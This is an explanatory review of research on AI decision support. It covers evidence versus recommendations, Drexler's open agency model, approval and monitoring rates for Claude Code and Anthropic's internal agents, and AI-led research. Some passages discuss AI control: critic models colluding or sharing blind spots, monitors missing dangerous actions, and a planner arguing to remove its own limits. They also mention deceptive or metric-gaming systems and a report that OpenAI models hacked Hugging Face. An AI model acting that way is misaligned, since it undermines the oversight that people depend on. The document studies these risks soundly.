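Benk and Miller call this change a "hidden bias", but it is harmful only if the original threshold was better. Their participants were cautious to begin with, and the recommendations moved them closer to treating the two kinds of mistake equally. That may be an improvement in a word puzzle but could be dangerous in a criminal investigation. Giving people tools to explore alternatives did not prevent the shift when they also saw a recommendation, so showing evidence alongside a recommendation may not have the same effect as showing evidence alone.

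Benk and Miller also claim that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their evidence comes from comparing members of the public who differed in knowledge. They call for further tests with experts.

### Comments on the person's own plan

An AI can also wait for the user to propose something and then comment on it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with recommendations in an investment task. Twenty-one people, most with investing experience, chose from 31 funds on behalf of an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old.

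Every participant used two assistants, both built on GPT-4o. One recommended funds to buy or sell at the press of a button. The other asked for a written plan and returned it with comments in bold, for example about overlapping funds. It was instructed not to recommend particular funds.

| | Recommendations | Comments on a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined | 12.9 | 19.7 |
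| Additional countries in the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |

Both assistants led people to spread their money more widely across countries and industries, which reduces the risk that trouble in one market will ruin a portfolio. Comments improved the balance between countries slightly more than recommendations did, while recommendations improved the balance between industries slightly more. These differences were small compared with the variation between people, and Reicherts and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance.

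Reicherts and colleagues suggest that the drop from 86% confident to 43% satisfied could be a sign of over-reliance on the recommendations. They also suggest that people may have felt less responsible for choices that came from the AI, and so blamed it when they lost money. But satisfaction with a single result also depends on luck, and the researchers had invented the later share prices.

The written plan took about eight minutes, which accounts for most of the extra time. It also had the drawback of cognitive forcing, because people who had already worked out a detailed plan tended to dismiss the comments. One participant admitted he looked for sentences that confirmed his strategy. Eleven people preferred the recommendations and ten preferred the comments. Those who preferred the recommendations found them easier to act on and more likely to suggest something new.

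Reicherts and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which pilots decided where to divert an aircraft. The AI recommended an airport, gathered relevant information throughout the decision, including constraints at nearby airports, or did both. Pilots were more willing to accept the continuous information than the recommendation, and less likely to rely on it when they shouldn't. They decided faster when the AI provided both.

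### One answer or several from a language model

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test comparing one answer with several. European law requires people who report illegal content to a social media company to explain why it is illegal. In the experiment, 450 people went through a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and chose which provision of German criminal law each illegal post broke.

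One group had an assistant that highlighted a single provision and gave a short reason. A second group had an assistant that gave arguments for and against several provisions, and a third group had no AI. Both assistants were designed to give each participant correct help with one illegal post and wrong help with the other.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for several provisions chose the right one more often than people who saw a single suggestion, and their mistakes were closer to the right answer. The advantage was clearest when the AI's error was plausible or its suggestion was too broad, the kind of mistake that can lead a company to remove lawful posts. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was right, but it did not improve people's written reasons and sometimes made them worse than those of people without AI.

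This experiment supports Le and colleagues' finding with a newer kind of AI and a more realistic task. It has the same weakness, though, because the AI was wrong about half of the illegal posts. The experiment therefore doesn't show which assistant would produce better reports if the AI were wrong about one post in 20.

A simpler approach is to show people the AI's two best answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Compared with no help, seeing two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

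The paper interprets this gap as over-reliance. But on the questions the model got wrong, people did no worse than they did without help, and their average gain over all 122 questions was about 10 points. Some gap is unavoidable, because a list of two answers is less likely to contain the right one when the model's first choice is wrong. The comparison with no help can't show whether giving people two answers works better than giving them one.

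Language models can also write persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model explained them. Much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, so accuracy hardly changed. This breakdown by correctness was exploratory, but it is a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as evidence.

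Original sources may be more useful. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI's verdict and the source documents on the same screen. About two-thirds opened every document, and they evaluated the AI's output successfully whichever explanation they saw. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, also reports that people relied less on the AI's advice when they used the documents. More careful people may be more likely to open documents, so the documents may not be the only cause.

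A weight of evidence calculated by the AI's own model usually can't contradict the AI the way a source document can, which may be why the evaluative group had no way to discover the mistake about the high-priced house. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose that several models with different sources present arguments that support or attack one another. This might expose errors that a single model would miss, but the paper is a research agenda and does not test the idea.

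### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| Type of experiment | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
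|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the studies show how much the relative skill of people and AI matters. The AI was 73% accurate at both. People alone were 81% accurate at identifying birds, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

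On average, adding an explanation or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference to these results. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (2026, first released in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues think this is because participants rarely had a chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the pooled results included conditions in which people were told the right answer after each decision.

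Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results, comparing people who used AI with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. People who received both explanations and the right answers did about 0.30 standard deviations better than that benchmark, although the uncertainty interval included zero. Those who received explanations without the right answers did 0.31 standard deviations worse. People who learn the right answers can discover which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

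Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. None of the experiments randomly assigned whether people learned the right answers, so the studies that gave this feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Many operators also never get such feedback, such as judges who jail a defendant, or get misleading feedback, such as players in the road-salting game.

The pooled results come from older systems than people use now. Le and colleagues also used simple statistical models, as did Kornowicz, and Benk and Miller fixed GPT-4's accuracy at 70%. Current models are much better at many tasks, so more decisions now resemble the hotel reviews, where the AI is better than the person and human involvement makes the result worse. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes that a layperson could spot. The older experiments are a better guide to how people react to verdicts and evidence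 than to how much either helps today. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) adds that the best form of support depends on the task.

### Should people simply follow an accurate system?

If the AI is better than the person, designing displays of evidence seems pointless, because people could just follow its recommendations. The house-price experiment partly supports this objection. People who saw evidence for all three prices disagreed with 47% of the AI's wrong answers and 24% of its right ones. If they disagreed at the same rates with an AI that was 95% accurate, then over 100 houses they would correct at most about two of its five errors and introduce 23 new ones.

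They would probably disagree less often with such a reliable AI. But to do better than following it, they would have to reject fewer than about 2.5% of its right answers while still catching 47% of the wrong ones. A specialist with information the AI lacks might manage this, but most people judging house prices from six features would do better to follow the AI.

The answer changes if some errors are much worse than others. If each error people catch would have done ten times as much harm as each one they introduce, catching two roughly makes up for introducing 23. This could be true of a doctor checking an AI that occasionally misses a melanoma, if wrongly disagreeing with it usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy. The same doctor should be much slower to overrule the AI when it recommends a biopsy.

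High average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy in the cases that matter, as when Patriot misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles. To follow a system safely, people need to know how often a particular output is correct in conditions like the present ones.

Measuring accuracy also can't settle a disagreement about how much risk to accept. Nearly all these experiments avoided that problem by using questions with a known answer, such as a price, an income or a provision of law.

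People and AI can also divide the work, so that people don't have to either follow the AI or recheck everything it does. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, the combination outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few experiments the gain could be due to chance.

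## AI systems that draw up plans for people to choose from

In most of the experiments so far, researchers drew up the options in advance. In a real project, someone has to come up with them, and language models can now do much of this work. If the models plan better than the people using them, those people need a way to draw on the plans without handing over the decision.

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, proposed a system of this kind in 2023 and called it the open agency model. In an open agency, people state a goal, several models generate plans for reaching it, and other models criticise the plans and set out the trade-offs. People then choose a plan, and systems with limited tasks, budgets and deadlines carry it out. Drexler contrasts this with a single AI agent that has its own goal, plans in private and acts on its plans. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable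 World*, he argues that the model would also work with AI that outperforms people in every role in an open agency.

### Building a vaccine factory

Drexler's examples of suitable projects include building a factory and developing a drug, which need many skills and take a long time. Suppose a health ministry wants to produce 50 million doses of vaccine a year within three years, for about $200 million. It gives this goal to several planning models, which generate dozens of plans. Critic models rule out most of them and report on three. (The figures are invented.)

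| Plan | Cost | Ready in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large factory | $180 million | 30 months | One fault can stop all production |
| Two small factories | $230 million | 36 months | Needs more trained staff |
| Convert an existing drug plant | $120 million | 18 months | Can make only one type of vaccine |

The second plan is $30 million over budget. A planner that treated the $200 million budget as a fixed limit would have left it out, and the ministry would not have learned that spending the extra money could protect it against a shutdown.

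Suppose the officials choose the two small factories. One system then orders equipment and can spend up to $5 million without further approval. Another schedules the builders, and a third designs the ventilation. Separate monitoring systems compare progress with the plan. If monitoring shows that one site needs deeper foundations, the planning models generate revised plans and the officials choose again.

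On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, choosing a plan is at level 3, where the computer narrows the options to a few. Ordering equipment is closer to level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person. The ministry keeps control of a few large decisions and leaves thousands of small ones to machines.

### The safety claim

Drexler argues that an AI system can be highly capable without having an open-ended goal. He accepts that a system that persistently pursues such a goal could have reasons to gather resources, hide its plans and resist being given new goals, which is a common worry about very capable AI agents.

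In the factory project, the ministry can change the goal by giving the planning models a new prompt. The models have to write down their plans because other systems will carry them out, so people and critics can read the plans too. The purchasing system has a fixed task and a deadline, and does better by spending less, so acquiring more money or power would not help it succeed.

Drexler also claims that the whole arrangement can be trustworthy even if some of its parts are not, because a bad plan has to get past several critics. Suppose each of three critic models misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss it about 10% of the time, which is only half as often as a single critic would.

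Companies train their models on much of the same text, so some shared blind spots are likely. Drexler also allows a single large model to fill several roles, which could make the problem worse. To prevent models from failing together or colluding, he relies on diverse training, opposing roles and limits on communication.

AI systems may not keep to such limits. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training of its models after finding that they had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack is weak evidence on whether critics with opposing roles would collude, but it is a reason not to assume that a system will do only what its designers intended.

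Drexler acknowledges other risks, including deceptive systems, systems that game their measure of success, and deliberate misuse. He sees these as problems of engineering and governance. He also thinks someone may build dangerous agents outside any such arrangement, and says that preventing the harm could require human cooperation that is hard to achieve.

### Whoever drafts the options can steer the choice

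The ministry can choose any of the three plans that the models selected. The experiments on option sets showed that a list can influence a choice even when it contains no recommendation.

Competition between planners helps if at least one of them proposes what the others leave out. The ministry could ask one model for plans unlike those already on the list, or ask the critics to report the best plan they rejected and why. Neither step would help if the ministry set too narrow a goal. If it asks for plans to build a vaccine factory, it may never hear that it could buy enough vaccine from a neighbouring country.

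*Tools want to become agents* describes how even honest planning could lead people to give up control. A planner has to make the best use of its owner's resources, and one of the most useful may be the planner itself, so the best plan it can find may put it in charge. In the factory project, letting the purchasing system sign any contract without asking might save four months. If the critics correctly confirmed the saving, the officials would have a good reason to remove the $5 million limit. The ministry could guard against this by fixing the limits before planning starts and rejecting any plan that loosens them.

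### Judging plans beyond one's expertise

Officials can compare costs and completion dates, but few could tell whether a ventilation design would keep a vaccine sterile. Drexler replies that institutions already carry out projects that no single person fully understands. Moon missions succeed, for example, because planners, decision makers and operating teams each do their part and others check the results.

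This reply is only partly reassuring, because officials who rely on human experts can often look at their past work or get a second opinion from someone with different training. With AI critics, much depends on whether officials can check the critics' claims. An official can look up a critic's claim that one of the sites flooded in 1998. But if two critics disagree about an airflow simulation, an official who can't follow either argument may side with the better-written one. In experiments, persuasive explanations from language models have led people to follow more wrong predictions, and tests of evaluative AI had mixed results even on simple questions.

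In Drexler's model, systems also act in small steps, so monitoring can expose a bad plan before the ministry has spent most of the money. This works well for delays and rising costs, but less well for a flaw that goes unnoticed until a contaminated batch reaches patients.

Specialists may face the same difficulty. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps that people and models chose in research sessions. The best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results depend on which sessions Anthropic used and how it judged the steps. If the 64% figure is right, a researcher who sees both suggestions has to pick the better one more than 64% of the time to improve on always accepting the model's.

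### Speed and competition

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that it is not enough for AI to inform people and leave all the actions to them. He calls a system limited to this role a tool AI, and one that acts on its own an agent AI. He expects tool AIs to be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agent AIs.

Part of the reason is that waiting for a person takes time. But Branwen also argues that choosing its own actions makes a system better at thinking. An agent can decide what data to collect, how long to work on a problem and which software to use, while a tool is limited to what people give it. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, adds that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

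One reply is that language models get much of their ability from learning to predict existing text, which does not require them to act. If so, a tool might be nearly as intelligent as an agent, but it would still have to wait for people to choose a plan.

Drexler's model avoids part of the objection because its systems do act, within limits. He accepts a single agent for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving. For large projects, he argues that combining planning, choosing, acting and auditing in one opaque system would have significant drawbacks without making things much simpler.

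Waiting for people to decide delays work more when the system has to ask often. A ministry that takes a week to choose a plan adds less than 1% to the length of a 30-month project. A programmer who takes 30 seconds to approve each of 200 commands adds 100 minutes to a job that an agent might otherwise finish in an hour. Competition is therefore likely to make people stop approving individual commands well before they stop choosing between plans.

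Human decisions also take up a larger share of the time as the rest of the work gets faster. If review takes one day of a five-day job, doing everything else instantly makes the job only five times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in this position can accept the delay, review less, or let another AI do the reviewing.

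### What a high approval rate can mean

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In its original default mode, it asked permission for each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented.

The 97% approval rate could mean that users read the requests carefully and nearly all were fine, or that most users clicked "yes" without reading. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 commands are dangerous. Users who approve 97% reject 300. Those 300 could include all 10 dangerous commands or none of them, and the approval rate would be the same.

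The figure also leaves out many commands that users had exempted from review. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

To test whether people check an AI system's requests before approving them, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work in a simulated coding environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which replaces the user's review of each action with an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

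On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Users can still choose manual approval, and the software switches to manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

The experiment is good evidence that people stop checking repeated requests, but weaker evidence about how much safer auto mode is in practice. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where a mistake would have affected them. The figures include how many dangerous commands the check blocked, but not how many safe ones it blocked in the same experiment, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agents run for longer, but it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

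Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Also, a model graded the harm.

The higher rejection rate for plans is encouraging for Drexler's approach, since it suggests that people think harder about a plan than about the two-hundredth command. But users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want the work done in a different style. The experiment included no deliberately dangerous plans, so it can't show how often users would catch one.

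In an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These findings are compatible because someone who approves actions one by one can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. More interruptions therefore don't show that experienced users check more overall. The Greek Courier's repost of the study includes Anthropic's caution that some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing the default to suit an existing preference.

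gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December. Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. They may also have become less watchful, and the number of interventions isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

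### Who decides what in AI laboratories

AI companies now use their models to help develop new ones. OpenAI aims to have a model that can work as an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

A laboratory could say that people set its research priorities whether its researchers think of the projects themselves or approve a list that a model drew up. In the second case, however, the model could steer the researchers by leaving projects off the list.

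In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its own research AI does. It rates tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works without human involvement). At level 3, the AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

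A task counts as one that Claude "leads" even if a person decides what to study, asks Claude to run the experiment and checks the result. The 26% figure measures how much of the work Claude can do with little direction, and gives almost no information about who chose the goal.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that the company sampled 20% of its work each week in July, and that an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. If the models rate borderline tasks too generously, the 26% figure is too high. A constant error would not explain the rise from under 1%, but a change in how the models rate tasks could explain some of it.

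Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People can't approve each action at that scale. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from August, or about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people. Like a high approval rate, a low blocking rate could mean either that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor misses it when they do.

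People have a role in choosing research goals partly because models are still bad at it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at well-specified experiments but still had large gaps in judgment about which goals to pursue. If those gaps close, companies will have to decide whether people should keep choosing the goals even when models would choose better.

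In November 2026, an outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also found that people remained in control of Anthropic's research and used AI mostly as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express. METR, which spent 11 weeks on the assessment, saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Keeping people in charge therefore seems compatible with much faster progress, although nobody can say how much faster the work would go without them.

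Outsiders have limited means of checking these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing this evidence would have helped other companies speed up.

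### When the trade-offs are clear and the choice is still hard

Drexler's model leaves the choice of a plan to people, who still have to decide what matters to them. The choice is sometimes easy. If the ministry needs vaccine within two years and any type will do, only the converted drug plant qualifies among the three plans, and a computer could pick it.

In other cases, people can understand every figure and still not know which option is better. Suppose the officials can't decide between having one type of vaccine in 18 months and several types in 36. If they were indifferent, any small advantage should settle the matter, but they might still be unable to decide if the faster plan became $1 million cheaper. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

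More accurate forecasts may not resolve a choice like this. An AI could help by showing which priorities favour which plan, or by finding a new plan that avoids the conflict, such as converting the old plant now and adding a second production line later. Recommending a plan would be harder to justify, because the AI would have to assume a weighting that the officials have not settled on. The recommendation might also be especially influential, as a preset choice was when seriously ill patients filled in an advance directive.

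Some choices also change the person who makes them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences, and her best-known example is having a first child. People can't fully know what being a parent will be like for them until they become one, and by then they may care about different things.

An AI could tell someone that 90% of parents in similar circumstances are glad they had children. But 90% of similar people without children might also be glad they had none, because each group has come to value the life it has. The person would then have to decide whether to go by their present priorities or by those they would have as a parent, and a better forecast of either life would not settle that.
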